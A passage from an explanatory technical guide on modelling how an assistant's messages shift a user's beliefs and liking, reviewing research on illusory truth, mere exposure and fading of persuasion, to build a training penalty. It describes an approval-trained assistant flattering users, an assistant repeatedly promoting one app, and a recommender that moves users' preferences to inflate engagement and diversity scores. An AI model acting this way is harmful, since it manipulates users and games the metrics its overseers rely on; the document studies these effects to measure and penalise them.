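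The sensitivity test should use the filter, with Kim's multipliers of 1.75 and 0.5. It is most relevant when the subject is political, when the conversation is angry, or when the user has something to lose, as Ines has. An article that normally moves people by 5 points would then move those who welcome it by 8.75 and the others by 2.5. If the assistant sends the same article to everyone and half of them welcome it, the average is 5.6 points and the default is close enough. If training on approval has taught the assistant to tell each user what they want to hear, users welcome every message, and the default misses more than 40 per cent of the shift. If the penalty changes much under this test, the developer should run an experiment on the assistant's own users before relying on either set of numbers.

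Arguing should have its own term, because the evidence for its effect comes from random assignment and the assistant can lead users to argue. The gap between people who had argued for a proposal and people who had argued against it was 7 points if they learned their side late and 12 if they knew it from the start. Both groups argued, on opposite sides, so half of each gap, about 4 to 6 points, is a reasonable first guess for how far arguing shifts one user. The term should apply only to arguments that the user wouldn't have written under the baseline. If Ines would have written her post anyway, the assistant didn't cause the shift that came from writing it.

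A general backfire term isn't justified. A builder can still give particular messages, such as an opposing party's endorsement of a policy, a likelihood ratio below 1 for particular groups if an experiment on similar people has found that effect and a second one has confirmed it. The vaccine result comes closest to this standard, but only for intentions and only among people already averse to the vaccine.

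A mistaken backfire term would do more harm than a missing one. Suppose an argument for fasting moves Ines 5 points toward it and a caveat moves her back 2.5, so a reply with both moves her 2.5 points. If the model wrongly predicts that the caveat will backfire and move her 1 point further toward fasting, it will predict a shift of 6 points for the balanced reply and 5 for the one-sided reply. The penalty would then train the assistant to leave the caveat out.

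## Adding the effect of repetition on belief

Over six weeks the assistant may tell Ines a dozen times that fasting lengthens life, mostly without giving her a new reason. Under the basic updating rule, a bare repeat has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should leave her belief where it was. In experiments, though, people rate statements they have met before as truer than new ones, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. (Repetition can also make people like a thing more, but that is a change in attitude and needs its own term.)

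### The standard experiment

*The Trajectory of Truth* (Henderson, Simons and Barr, 2021) reports a large version of the usual design. Its 567 British participants first read 64 trivia statements, half of them true, and sorted each into a topic such as geography or sport. They then rated 16 of those statements and 16 new ones from 1 (definitely false) to 7 (definitely true). The researchers chose statements that people in a pretest were unsure about, and rotated them so that each was old for some participants and new for others. Participants rated the old statements 4.80 on average and the new ones 4.12.

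The usual explanation is fluency, the ease with which people process something. Repetition makes a statement easier to process, and people treat that ease as a sign of truth. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, cite experiments in which an easy-to-read font or easily understood speech made statements seem truer without any repetition. *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect* uses response times to separate the stages of the judgment. It attributes the effect to easier reading, faster accumulation of information in favour of the statement, and a bias towards answering "true". The bias is a concern for anyone building a user model, because a user who is more inclined to answer "true" may not have changed any belief that she would act on.

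### How large the effect is

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combines 366 effects from 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correction for small-study effects, the estimate is g = 0.37 (95 per cent interval 0.30 to 0.44). The uncorrected average, given in the supplement, is 0.57.

The gap exists because the smaller studies reported larger effects. The correction, called PEESE, uses each study's sampling variance to estimate the effect in an extremely large study. Ye and colleagues left it out of their first manuscript. In the meta-analysis's published review file, a statistical reviewer objected that the estimates were probably inflated without it and called PEESE a pragmatic and conservative method.

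Missing data add further uncertainty. Henderson, Westwood and Simons (2021), in *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect*, gave up a planned meta-analysis because so many papers didn't report the statistics needed to calculate an effect size. Ye and colleagues filled the gaps in their data with typical values, and their uncorrected average ranges from 0.46 to 0.65 depending on the values used. The true effects also vary between settings, with a standard deviation of about 0.5 before the correction.

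Raw answers from experiments give a closer estimate of the change in belief that a user model needs. *Introducing the Truth Effect Database (TED)* (Lesche and Stump, 2026) describes a public collection of individual answers from truth-effect experiments. The analysis on TED's website covers 56 studies and about 12,000 people. On rating scales converted to run from 0 to 1, repetition raises the average rating by 0.08 (interval 0.07 to 0.10). When people can only answer "true" or "false", repetition multiplies the odds of "true" by 1.79, so a typical person would answer "true" to about 50 per cent of new statements and 65 per cent of repeated ones.

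The second figure is larger because a forced choice exaggerates small shifts. Someone who goes from 0.49 to 0.51 changes her answer. A builder should use the rating-scale figure to update Ines's log-odds, rather than adding 0.58, the logarithm of 1.79. A move from 0.50 to 0.58 on the rating scale is an increase of 0.32 in log-odds. This is still approximate, because it treats a rating as a probability.

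TED also gives a standardized effect of 0.70, nearly twice the corrected figure in the meta-analysis. One reason is that the analysis averages each person's ratings of many statements, which removes most of the noise in single ratings, and then divides by the variation in those averages. Suppose people's underlying averages have a standard deviation of 0.11 and single ratings vary by a further 0.25. The same 0.08 shift in belief gives an effect of 0.29 when divided by the spread of single ratings and 0.71 when divided by the spread of averages over a hundred ratings.

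The divisor can't explain the whole difference, because many published papers also report the spread of averages. TED's estimate has no small-study correction and includes only experiments with open data. It also leaves out experiments in which people rated only old or only new statements, and the effect tends to be larger when people rate a mix of both.

The divisor may explain part of the gap between 0.57 and 0.37. In TED's list, the three studies with more than 900 participants used 12 to 24 statements, while nearly all the studies with fewer than 100 participants used more than 50 statements. With the spreads above, the same shift of 0.08 gives an effect size of about 0.5 with 12 statements and 0.7 with 200. If the wider literature has this pattern, small studies would report larger effects even without publication bias, and the correction for that bias would remove too much. A builder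 can avoid the problem by using the shift of 0.08 directly.

### Differences between people

In TED's rating-scale experiments, the effect of repetition varies widely between people, with a standard deviation of 0.10, which is larger than the average effect. If the effects follow a bell curve, about one person in five would believe statements less after repetition.

Researchers disagree about whether these differences are lasting traits. In *Truth by repetition reliably differs between people over time*, De keersmaecker, Wiernik and colleagues (2025) tested 113 people in one experiment and 430 in another, each in five sessions over 33 days. They report that the differences were reliable and stable. The effect ranged from practically absent to large, but they found no evidence that repetition consistently lowers anyone's belief.

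Calio, Nadarevic and Musch (2025), in *Assessing the truth effect's reliability and test–retest stability*, found almost the opposite. They tested 166 people twice, about a week apart. Repetition raised ratings in both sessions, but the size of a person's effect in the first session didn't predict its size in the second (r = 0.04, interval −0.11 to 0.19). Even within a session, a person's effect on half of the statements didn't predict their effect on the other half.

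Calio and colleagues blame unreliable measures, since each session had only 20 old and 20 new statements, but that is probably not the full explanation. If their participants had differed as much as those in TED, a test of this length should have produced a correlation of roughly 0.6. *A Psychometrics of Individual Differences in the Truth Effect* reports that reliability varies considerably between studies, because they differ in the number of statements and in how well they distinguish real differences between people from noise.

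A builder therefore can't rely on a short test of Ines's personal susceptibility. The user model can still simulate a population with a spread of susceptibilities, none of them below zero. The cautious assumption for a penalty is that each simulated person's susceptibility stays the same for all six weeks. If it changed at random between sessions, large and small effects would partly average out.

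### What strengthens, weakens or reverses it

**Reading for accuracy.** In *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025) showed people statements about fictional products. The 527 people who only read the statements later rated them as truer than new ones. Another 519 people judged whether each statement was true when they first saw it, and later rated old and new statements about the same. So if the assistant asked Ines whether a claim seemed right when she first heard it, she might be less likely to believe it more after hearing it again. This protection may not last, since Bell and colleagues cite an experiment in which the effect returned after a week.

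**Delay.** Henderson and colleagues tested the same people again after a day, a week and a month, using different statements from the first session each time:

| Time since reading | Old minus new, on the 7-point scale | Share of the immediate effect |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| One day | 0.39 | 0.57 |
| One week | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| One month | 0.14 | 0.21 |

The effect shrinks by almost half within a day, but between one week and one month it takes more than three weeks to shrink by a similar proportion, so no single half-life fits the decline. A 2010 meta-analysis found no relation between delay and effect size, but it mostly compared different studies with different tasks. Henderson and colleagues varied the delay directly and fixed their analysis in advance, so their figures deserve more weight.

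**Number of repetitions.** In two experiments by Hassan and Barber, people saw trivia statements up to 9 times in one and up to 27 in the other, then rated them a week later. Belief rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so the second exposure added the most and each later one added less. The first experiment had only 51 people in its final sample. *Repetition in Naturalistic Settings* gives better evidence for everyday life. In that study, 435 people received statements by text between 1 and 16 times over 15 days. The first repetitions again added the most, but belief kept rising with later ones.

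Repetition can also look like a sales pitch. Hassan and Barber describe a study in which a newspaper interview repeated one claim about microcredit up to seven times. Repetition made the claim more believable, but it also led readers to see an attempt to persuade them, which lowered their belief. Ines might react this way to an assistant that brings up fasting in every reply.

**Prior knowledge.** Knowing that a statement is false does not reliably prevent repetition from increasing belief in it. *Repetition increases perceived truth equally for plausible and implausible statements* (Fazio, Rand and Pennycook, 2019) uses a simulation and a preregistered experiment to argue that repetition raises belief in all statements, including obviously false ones. In TED, the effect has a standard deviation of 0.03 between statements, much less than between people. Adding a constant to the log-odds fits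 these findings reasonably well. Adding 0.32 raises a belief of 0.50 to 0.58, but a belief of 0.02 only to 0.03. However, most of this research used trivia, and Henderson and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to strongly held beliefs.

Ruhr University Bochum's *Why we believe what we click* (2026) describes eight online experiments with nearly 1,000 participants. The effect of repetition on belief was stronger for information that people had selected themselves, for instance by clicking on a headline. Ines asks the assistant her own questions, so experiments in which researchers choose the statements may understate the effect on her.

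**Cues about truth.** Some experiments tell participants that a statement is true or false, or that its source is reliable or not. The supplement to the meta-analysis gives corrected effects for each kind of cue:

| Cue | Number of effects | g | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 287 | 0.43 | 0.36 to 0.50 |
| Reliable source | 16 | 0.64 | 0.40 to 0.87 |
| Unreliable source | 16 | −0.21 | −0.44 to 0.02 |
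| Wording that casts doubt on the statement | 10 | 0.01 | −0.27 to 0.29 |
| Label saying "false" | 5 | 0.27 | −0.03 to 0.57 |
| Immediate feedback that it is false | 2 | −0.58 | −1.12 to −0.04 |
| Later feedback that it is false | 7 | −0.90 | −1.31 to −0.50 |

A negative value means that people rated old statements as less true than new ones. An unreliable source removes the effect and may reverse it, while feedback that a statement is false reverses it. "False" labels did not reliably reduce the effect. Every estimate except the one in the first row is based on 16 or fewer effects, and the estimate for immediate feedback is based on two. A builder can use the table for the direction of an effect but should be reluctant to copy its numbers.

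The evidence on sources also conflicts. In the first experiment by Bell and colleagues, labeling statements as advertising or as scientific studies had no significant effect on later ratings. Participants may have forgotten which label went with which statement, or they may not have thought that advertising is usually false.

### A repetition term

The following term rises quickly at first and then levels off:

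repetition term = F₁ × log₂(1 + n) × D(t)

Here n is the number of times Ines has already encountered the claim, and F₁ is the effect, in log-odds, of one earlier encounter. D(t) is the share of the effect that remains t days after the last encounter, taken from the delay table. A logarithm grows without limit, so the builder should cap n at 16, the highest number in the text-message study. The largest possible effect is then 4.1 times F₁.

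TED's average gives an F₁ of about 0.32. If 0.08 is inflated by as much as the uncorrected average in the meta-analysis, the shift is about 0.05 and F₁ is about 0.2, which is a sensible lower value to test. The logarithm roughly agrees with both experiments that measured the effect after a week. Hassan and Barber's participants rated statements 0.73 points higher on a six-point scale if they had seen them one to nine times before. If the curve holds exactly, a single earlier reading accounts for 0.31 of those points, or 0.06 of the length of the scale. The equivalent one-week figure from Henderson and colleagues is 0.045.

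The builder should recalculate the term from n each time and keep it separate from the evidence Ines has received. Adding the term to her belief again after every message would make its effect grow without limit. With F₁ = 0.32, one encounter with a claim raises her belief in it from 0.30 to 0.34 a day later. Four encounters raise it to 0.40, and sixteen to 0.47. If each of the sixteen counted as much as the first, it would reach 0.89.

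Because the term levels off, the induced shift depends on how often she hears the claim elsewhere. If she would see it eight times in newspapers anyway, eight more mentions by the assistant add 0.29 in log-odds before any fading. If she would never see it otherwise, the same eight mentions add 1.01. A wrong guess about the newspapers therefore doesn't cancel out when the developer compares the assistant's policy with the baseline. The mistake matters most for obscure claims, where the assistant may be the only source.

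### When repetition is evidence

The word "illusory" implies that people are making a mistake. Orchinik, Rand and Bhui (2024), in *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect*, argue that believing repeated statements more is rational when a source usually tells the truth but sometimes makes errors. Suppose a source chooses afresh what to say each time, and any given true claim is 1.2 times as likely to appear as any given false one. Each appearance then multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 1.2, and five appearances multiply them by about 2.5. If false claims are more likely to appear and the ratio is 0.8, five appearances cut the odds to a third. (This simplified version of their model ignores the slight evidence from the occasions when the claim did not appear.)

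*The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* tested the prediction with 4,947 participants by varying how honest the environment was. Participants saw 16 news headlines over three rounds and said whether they would like, comment on or share them. Twelve of the headlines were true in one condition and four in the other, but both conditions included three true and three false headlines that appeared again in the final test. According to the abstract, the effect of repetition was substantially smaller when most headlines were false. Most people in that condition showed no effect, and some seemed to believe a headline less when it was repeated.

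Bell and colleagues tested a similar idea with advertising and got a different result. Repetition had the same effect whether 20 or 60 per cent of the statements came from advertisements. The two results are compatible if people adjust to a source that is mostly wrong but not to one that is merely biased. In that case, Ines's response to repetition would depend on whether she has caught the assistant in errors, and knowing that it was trained to please her would do little to weaken the effect. A builder could test this by setting F₁ to zero for users who think the assistant is usually wrong.

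The rational account also doesn't justify every effect of repetition on Ines. It applies only when each repetition is at least partly a new choice by the source. Ines learns something from each of three friends who independently tell her that fasting lengthens life, but if the assistant describes the same trial three times, she has still learned about only one trial. People could be using fluency to keep count in both cases, and it would mislead them only when the same evidence is repeated.

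The experiments measure the total change in ratings after an earlier encounter, including any part that comes from sensible inference. A builder who accepts the rational account and gives each repeat a likelihood ratio above 1 would therefore count the same effect twice by also adding the familiarity term. For one encounter, the measured change is about 0.32 in log-odds, which takes a person from 0.50 to 0.58. If the model treats the encounter as evidence worth 0.32 and adds another 0.32 for familiarity, it predicts 0.65.

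The same mistake can occur with the first message. A persuasive article moves people by roughly 0.2 to 0.3 in log-odds, and an experiment that measures this already includes any familiarity created by reading the article. The model should therefore subtract the first encounter from the repetition term. Once Ines has met the claim at least once:

log-odds = prior log-odds + effect of new evidence + F₁ × [log₂(1 + n) − 1] × D(t)

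If the builder instead calculated the likelihood ratio by grading the trial itself, the ratio doesn't include the effect of familiarity, so the builder should remove the "− 1". The builder should count a message that the claim is false as evidence against it, without deducting anything extra for the negative effects in the table of cues.

Suppose the assistant makes a case for fasting worth 0.25, then repeats the conclusion three times in the same conversation. The equation moves Ines from 0.30 to 0.46. A model that counts every mention as another article and also adds the full repetition term moves her to 0.71. A penalty based on the second model would discourage repetition far too much, including repeated reminders to ask a doctor before she starts fasting.

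## Adding the effect of repetition on liking

An assistant can mention something often without making any claim about it. Suppose Ines's assistant always uses the same fasting app as its example when it explains how to plan meals. It never says the app is good, so the term for repeated claims doesn't apply, but she may come to like the app simply because she keeps coming across its name. Psychologists call this the mere-exposure effect.

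### The original experiments

Zajonc (1968), in *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, proposed that repeated exposure is enough to improve a person's attitude to something. In one experiment, 72 people learned to pronounce invented words, which they saw between 0 and 25 times each. Zajonc then told them that the words were Turkish adjectives and asked them to guess how good each word's meaning was on a scale from 0 to 6. All twelve words got better ratings from people who had seen them at least five times than from people who had seen them at most twice. When people only looked at Chinese-style characters, the same was true of eleven of the twelve. Ratings rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures.

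These experiments measured guesses about meaning, not liking. Zajonc also had students judge which word had the more favourable meaning in each of 154 pairs of opposites, such as "honest" and "dishonest". In 82 per cent of the pairs, the more favourable word was the more common one in print. Someone who has noticed this pattern could sensibly guess that a frequent word means something good, without having any feelings about it. Zajonc expected direct questions about liking to give the same results, and many later researchers have asked them.

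### Competing explanations

The most popular explanation is fluency, as it is for repeated claims. Here, people either enjoy the ease of processing something familiar or mistake that ease for liking. Zajonc himself proposed that people are wary of anything new and relax when nothing bad comes of it.

Mrkva and Van Boven (2020), in *Salience Theory of Mere Exposure*, argue that people like things they encounter often mainly because those things stand out from the things around them. They first compared earlier experiments in which people saw a Chinese character nine times. On a scale from −3 to 3, people rated it 0.77 on average if the other characters in the series appeared three times, but only 0.20 if the others appeared 81 times. Different researchers ran those experiments, so something else could explain the gap. Mrkva and Van Boven therefore ran their own experiment, varying relative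 and absolute exposure separately. Relative exposure increased liking, and absolute exposure had no significant effect.

If they are right, mentioning one fasting app nine times will affect Ines more when the assistant mentions each rival app three times than when it mentions each rival nine times. They also predict that standing out makes evaluations more extreme, so exposure should increase her liking less for something she already dislikes.

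Repetition may increase liking more when people mentally rehearse the repeated item. *Mental Rehearsal Increases Liking for Repeatedly Exposed Stimuli* reports this effect in six experiments with letters, invented words and abstract images. An assistant that asks Ines to recite her fasting schedule might therefore increase her liking for it more than one that only displays it.

### The size and shape of the effect

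In 1989 Robert Bornstein published a meta-analysis of about 200 studies. The average correlation between exposure and liking was 0.26, which corresponds to a d of about 0.54. The effect was moderate when several items appeared in the same series, but not significant when a series contained only one item.

Montoya, Horton and colleagues (2017), in *A re-examination of the mere exposure effect*, looked instead at the shape of the relationship between exposure and liking, using 268 curves from 81 articles. Liking rose with the first exposures and later fell, in an inverted U. They found this pattern for visual stimuli but not for sounds. Some music may still follow it, because Szpunar, Schellenberg and Pliner found an inverted U for the most realistic music when people listened attentively. When people heard that music in the background, they liked it more the more often they heard it.

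The evidence for the downturn is a negative quadratic term, which means that the best-fitting curve bends downwards. A curve that only levels off can also produce a negative term, so the evidence that liking eventually falls is weaker than the evidence that the curve bends. If liking rose exactly with the logarithm of one plus the number of exposures, it would never fall, but a parabola fitted to it at Zajonc's six exposure counts (0, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 25) would still peak at about 20 exposures and then fall.

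Van Dessel, Mertens and colleagues, in *Mere Exposure Effects on Implicit Stimulus Evaluation*, ran three large online experiments. They recruited 3,623 people and analysed the data of 2,896. Participants saw two invented words, or the names and logos of three invented food brands, up to twelve times each. They also rated how much they liked them from 1 to 9 and took one of three tests that measure liking indirectly:

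- The implicit association test measures whether people sort words faster when the invented word shares a key with pleasant words.
- In the affect misattribution procedure, people glimpse a brand and then judge whether an unrelated Chinese character is pleasant.
- The evaluative priming task measures whether glimpsing the invented word helps people to recognize pleasant words.

Exposure had a small effect on the implicit association test (d = 0.15 and 0.18 in two experiments), a very small one on the misattribution procedure (d = 0.06) and none on the priming task. The measure d is the average difference between each person's scores for the two items, divided by the standard deviation of those differences. Exposure raised ordinary ratings by only 0.13 points for words and 0.09 for brands.

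The next table shows the results by number of presentations, for participants who remembered correctly which item they had seen more often.

| Presentations compared | Implicit association test, d | Misattribution procedure, d | Rise in liking, 9-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 2 | 0.37 and 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.38 (words), 0.19 (brands) |
| 1 and 3 | 0.23 | not tested | not significant |
| 1 and 6 | 0.04 | not tested | not significant |
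| 1 and 12 | 0.25 and 0.17 | not tested | not significant |
| 0 and 12 | not tested | 0.09 | 0.15 (brands) |
| 2 and 12 | not tested | 0.04 | 0.04 (brands, not significant) |

Two presentations increased liking about as much as twelve. Most of the effect seems to come from having seen the item at all, though the differences between rows are uncertain. The figures probably overstate the effect on an average user, because in the first experiment only 52 per cent of participants remembered correctly, and the effect was not significant among the others.

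*Absence of a Mere-Exposure Effect in Older and Younger Adults*, by Chow, Rhodes and colleagues, reports four online experiments with 379 people. The researchers hoped to use the effect to help people settle into care homes, by showing them photographs of staff and residents before they moved. Participants saw 24 faces up to seven times each, then rated how much they would like those people and 24 new ones. Repetition made no difference in either age group. The data were 16 to 79 times as probable if repetition had no effect as under the alternative the researchers tested. Participants did prefer younger faces, so they weren't answering at random.

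Chow and colleagues suggest that people may be unwilling to call one stranger more likable than another for no reason, or that faces may be an exception. However, they chose their sample sizes to detect a small-to-medium effect, so they could easily have missed one as small as the change in ratings that Van Dessel and colleagues found.

### The equation of Curmei and colleagues

For recommender systems, Curmei and colleagues express mere exposure as a movement of the user's preference vector u towards the vector v of the item she has just seen:

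new u = u + γ × (v − u)

Each exposure reduces the remaining distance by a fraction γ, so after n exposures to the same item, (1 − γ)ⁿ of the original distance remains. With γ = 0.1, ten exposures close 65 per cent of the distance and twenty close 88 per cent. This is the averaging rule for attitudes, applied to an item instead of a message.

The equation also makes exposure to one topic lower a user's predicted liking for other topics, which nobody has shown mere exposure to do. Suppose Ines's vector is (0.2, 0.8), where the first number is her taste for fasting content and the second her taste for cooking content, and a pure fasting item is (1, 0). After ten exposures to such items, her vector is (0.72, 0.28). Her predicted rating of fasting content has risen from 0.20 to 0.72, but her predicted rating of cooking content has fallen from 0.80 to 0.28, although she has seen nothing about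 cooking. Mrkva and Van Boven's results on relative exposure give some support for such a drop in rival items in the same series, but not in everything else a person likes.

The value γ = 0.1 was a setting for simulations, not an estimate. The nearest estimate comes from *The mere exposure effect for consumer products* (Hekkert, Thurgood and Whitfield, 2013), which used pictures of plausible but fictitious products. Curmei and colleagues report that in this study each exposure raised a product's attractiveness rating by 0.2 points on a 7-point scale, but by only 0.03 points if the context drew attention to the product's appearance.

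To compare these numbers, suppose that Ines rates the fasting app at 40 out of 100 and that the item is at 100. A 7-point scale is six steps long, so 0.2 points on it equals 3.3 points on her scale, and 0.03 points equals 0.5.

| Source of the estimate | Implied γ | Distance closed by ten exposures |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation setting | 0.1 | 65% |
| Product pictures, inconspicuous | 0.056 | 44% |
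| Product pictures, conspicuous | 0.008 | 8% |
| Invented brands, 12 presentations against none | 0.003 | 3% |

The last row uses the 0.15-point rise from Van Dessel and colleagues. The simulated users respond more than twenty times as strongly as those participants did, so a builder who copied the setting along with the equation would predict far too large a shift from a barely measurable effect. Ines reads the assistant's replies on purpose, so the estimate for conspicuous exposures is more relevant to her than the one for inconspicuous exposures. A logo in the corner of the chat window might be closer to an inconspicuous exposure.

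### A version that turns down

In the equation, every exposure leaves the user closer to the item than before, so her rating rises towards a ceiling and never falls. This contradicts the inverted U. One way to allow a decline is to keep a count of exposures for each subject and calculate the gain from the count:

u = u₀ + g(n₁) × v₁ + g(n₂) × v₂ + …

g(n) = G × (n/N) × e^(1 − n/N)

Here u₀ is the user's preference without any exposure, and n₁ is the number of times she has encountered the first subject, whose vector is v₁. G is the largest gain, and N is the number of exposures at which it occurs. If the subjects' vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, exposure to one subject changes only the rating of that subject, so Ines's taste for cooking doesn't change.

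Van Dessel and colleagues write that the effect seems to shrink after about 10 to 20 presentations, so N = 15 is a natural first choice. The gain is then 17 per cent of G after one exposure, 65 per cent after five and 93 per cent after ten. It peaks at fifteen and falls to 74 per cent after thirty. Their own brand ratings would fit N = 5 better, because two presentations then produce a slightly larger gain than twelve. To represent relative exposure, the builder could count only an app's mentions above the average for its rivals.

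However, a curve that falls after its peak is dangerous to use in a penalty. With N = 15, thirty mentions of the app produce a smaller predicted shift than fifteen, so an assistant that has mentioned it fifteen times could lower its penalty by mentioning it another fifteen times. The builder should use the declining curve to predict how Ines will rate the app, but hold the gain at G after the peak when calculating the penalty. The penalty then doesn't depend on whether liking really falls or only levels off.

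### Surprise and adaptation

Curmei and colleagues add two other terms. One is for operant conditioning, the effect of pleasant and unpleasant surprises:

new u = u + γ × |s| × (sign(s) × v − u)

The surprise s compares the user's current rating with an average of her past ratings, in which recent ones count more. A positive surprise moves her preference towards the item, and a negative one moves it towards the item's opposite, −v.

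The printed formula for the surprise, s, has the wrong sign because it takes the arctangent of the past average minus the current rating. If Ines's past average is 0.2 and she rates a reply at 0.8, the formula gives −0.54 and moves her away from content that pleased her. The paper's text describes the opposite effect, so a builder should subtract the past average from the current rating. Curmei and colleagues also state that the arctangent keeps s between −1 and 1, but its range is −1.57 to 1.57. Dividing by 1.57 corrects this, and with both corrections the surprise in the example is 0.34.

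Even with these corrections, disappointment has more effect than pleasure. Suppose Ines's preference for fasting content is 0.6 and γ is 0.1. A pleasant surprise of 0.34 raises it by 0.014, while an equal disappointment lowers it by 0.055, because −1 is four times as far from 0.6 as 1 is. Curmei and colleagues acknowledge this asymmetry and say that real users might not show it. The asymmetry also contributes to the long waves in their simulated ratings. As a user's ratings climb, her expectations catch up, and then a slightly disappointing item can start a decline that ends in boredom.

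The evidence for this term is indirect. In the closest experiment Curmei and colleagues describe, many shoppers chose between two online shops according to things like price and shipping cost. A shopper who picks the cheaper shop has responded to an incentive, but her tastes may not have changed. The researchers concede that behaviourists studied behaviour, not preferences, and that applying the behaviourists' findings to preferences requires an extra assumption.

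The other term represents hedonic adaptation, the tendency of pleasure to return to its usual level. It pulls the preference back towards a fixed baseline vector b, whatever the user sees:

new u = u + γ × (b − u)

In their simulations, this pull has a strength of γ = 0.01, a tenth that of mere exposure. If an assistant keeps showing Ines the same item, the two forces balance when she has moved 91 per cent of the way from her baseline to the item. Adaptation this weak hardly limits the shift while the exposure lasts. It also doesn't produce an inverted U, because she approaches the balance point without overshooting it.

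The experiments behind this term mostly measured how people tire of a single item. Enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute of listening, and enjoyment of a painting fell by about 12 points over three viewings of 15 seconds. These results support making liking for a repeated item decline, as g(n) does, but they aren't evidence that a person's whole set of preferences drifts back to a fixed point.

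### A recommender that gains by moving its users

Curmei and colleagues used the mere-exposure equation to test whether common measures of a recommender's quality would show that it is changing its users. In their simulation, they measured engagement as the user's average rating and diversity as how evenly the recommendations are spread over the available items. If preferences never change, the best possible compromise between the two is a softmax recommender, which chooses at random but favours items with high predicted ratings.

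They compared the softmax recommender with what they call a persistent recommender, which also favours high ratings but offers only items in the direction the user's estimated preference has just moved. The persistent recommender did worse than softmax when preferences were fixed, as the theory requires, but did better on both engagement and diversity with γ = 0.1.

The persistent recommender succeeds by gradually moving users' preferences through the range of possible tastes. It always shows them content close to their current preference, so they rate it highly, and over time they see many kinds of content. A developer who looked only at the two scores would think this recommender was better for users. Curmei and colleagues say that deliberately changing users' preferences in this way is arguably undesirable, and conclude that the usual measures can fail when preferences change.

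The simulation shows only that this result is possible, because its users had just two dimensions of taste and followed the equation by construction, with a γ far above most of the measured values. Even so, the developer has to measure how far Ines's preferences move along the way as well as where they end up, because if they went full circle back to where they started, a penalty that compared only her final state with a stationary baseline would be zero.

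### From nonsense words to fasting

Most of the evidence concerns things that people had never seen before and had no reason to care about. Zajonc discusses an experiment by other researchers that used ordinary English words and found no effect of exposure. He wasn't surprised, since people may have already met such a word a thousand times. If liking follows the logarithm of exposure, ten exposures after the first thousand add about 1/240 as much liking as the first ten. If Ines had come across intermittent fasting thirty times before she opened the assistant, ten more mentions would add about 12 per cent as much as the first ten. The count n therefore has to include her earlier exposures and those she would have under the baseline.

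Products are closer to the experimental material than topics are. An app that Ines has never heard of is much like an invented brand, and Hekkert and colleagues found an effect with fictitious products. But they measured how attractive people found a design, which is quite different from installing an app or paying for it. *Examining the mere exposure effect in a marketing context*, a thesis, calls the findings of the marketing research it reviews limited and often equivocal.

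There is hardly any evidence on how repetition affects opinions. None of these experiments measured attitudes to a practice, such as fasting, or to a policy. Zajonc did find correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 between how often the names of countries, cities and plants appear in print and how much students liked them, but he pointed out that the causation may run the other way, since people may grow many roses because they like roses. The effect is uneven even for music. In a 1924 study that he describes, students heard classical and jazz records once a week for 25 weeks and came to like the classical records more, but not the jazz.

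A builder should therefore set the term to zero for subjects that the user already knows or has an opinion about, including fasting itself. For unfamiliar names and products, the brand experiment suggests a G of about 2 points out of 100. Fifteen exposures at the conspicuous rate of 0.5 points would add 7.5, which is a reasonable high value for a sensitivity test. Neither number would change the penalty much for one user and one app. The term matters more if the assistant favours the same app in conversations with millions of people, because shifting them all 2 points in the same direction could decide which app most of them choose.

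## Setting how fast induced changes fade

A two-point rise in Ines's liking for an app hardly matters if it fades before she chooses an app. The terms introduced so far predict how much a message changes her attitude, but only the repetition term, which has its own fading schedule, predicts how long the change lasts.

### Two ways to fade

Suppose the developer calculates the induced shift every day for several weeks and adds up the daily values. A shift of 10 points that lasts 3 days then counts for 30 point-days, the same as a shift of 1 point that lasts 30 days. The simplest rule for fading is exponential:

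shift after t days = S × 2^(−t/h)

If the first shift is S and its half-life is h days, the shift summed over a long enough period is about 1.44 × S × h. Doubling the half-life therefore raises the penalty as much as doubling the first shift.

A second rule lets a share r of the shift remain for good:

shift after t days = S × [r + (1 − r) × 2^(−t/h)]

The table applies both rules to a first shift of 10 points.

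| Rule | Day 10 | Day 30 | Day 60 | Total over 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, h = 2 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 29 |
| Exponential, h = 10 | 5.0 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 142 |
| Half remains (r = 0.5), h = 2 | 5.2 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 314 |
| No fading | 10 | 10 | 10 | 600 |

The second and third rows are nearly identical on day 10, so an experiment with only one follow-up, then, couldn't distinguish them. Yet their totals differ by a factor of more than two, and over a year the totals would be 144 and 1,839.

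In both rules, the gap between Ines's belief and her baseline fades. If newspapers would have raised her belief in fasting anyway, it drifts back to the level it would have reached through them, which may be noticeably higher than where it started.

### Opinion pieces and advertisements

The best evidence that part of an induced change lasts comes from Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*. They gave 3,571 online workers either nothing or one of five libertarian opinion pieces, including the flat-tax article, and asked for their views immediately, after 10 days and after 30 days. The average immediate effect was 0.52 standard deviations, according to the paper's *Errata*. About half remained after 10 days, with little further decline by day 30.

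Coppock and colleagues had expected the decline to continue. They suggest that an article brings considerations to mind, an effect that wears off, and also supplies information, which stays. Only 69 per cent of participants answered the last survey, but dropping out seemed unrelated to what they had read. The second survey included a distraction for half of those who took it, in case people were repeating their earlier answers.

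Television advertising seems to fade much faster. In *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (2011), Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues randomly assigned when and how heavily a Texas governor's campaign advertised in different media markets. According to J-PAL, a research centre for randomized evaluations, the advertisements moved opinion by about 5 points, but the effect lasted no more than a week after the campaign ended.

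Hill, Lo and colleagues (2013), in *How Quickly We Forget*, estimated the shape of the decline. They matched 12,467 interviews from the 2000 presidential campaign to the advertisements shown in each person's area over the previous six weeks, then fitted four curves. Applying their coefficients to a first shift of 10 points gives these results:

| Curve | Share left after t days | Half-life | Share left on day 42 | Total over 60 days |
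|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | e^(−0.071t) | 10 days | 5% | 139 |
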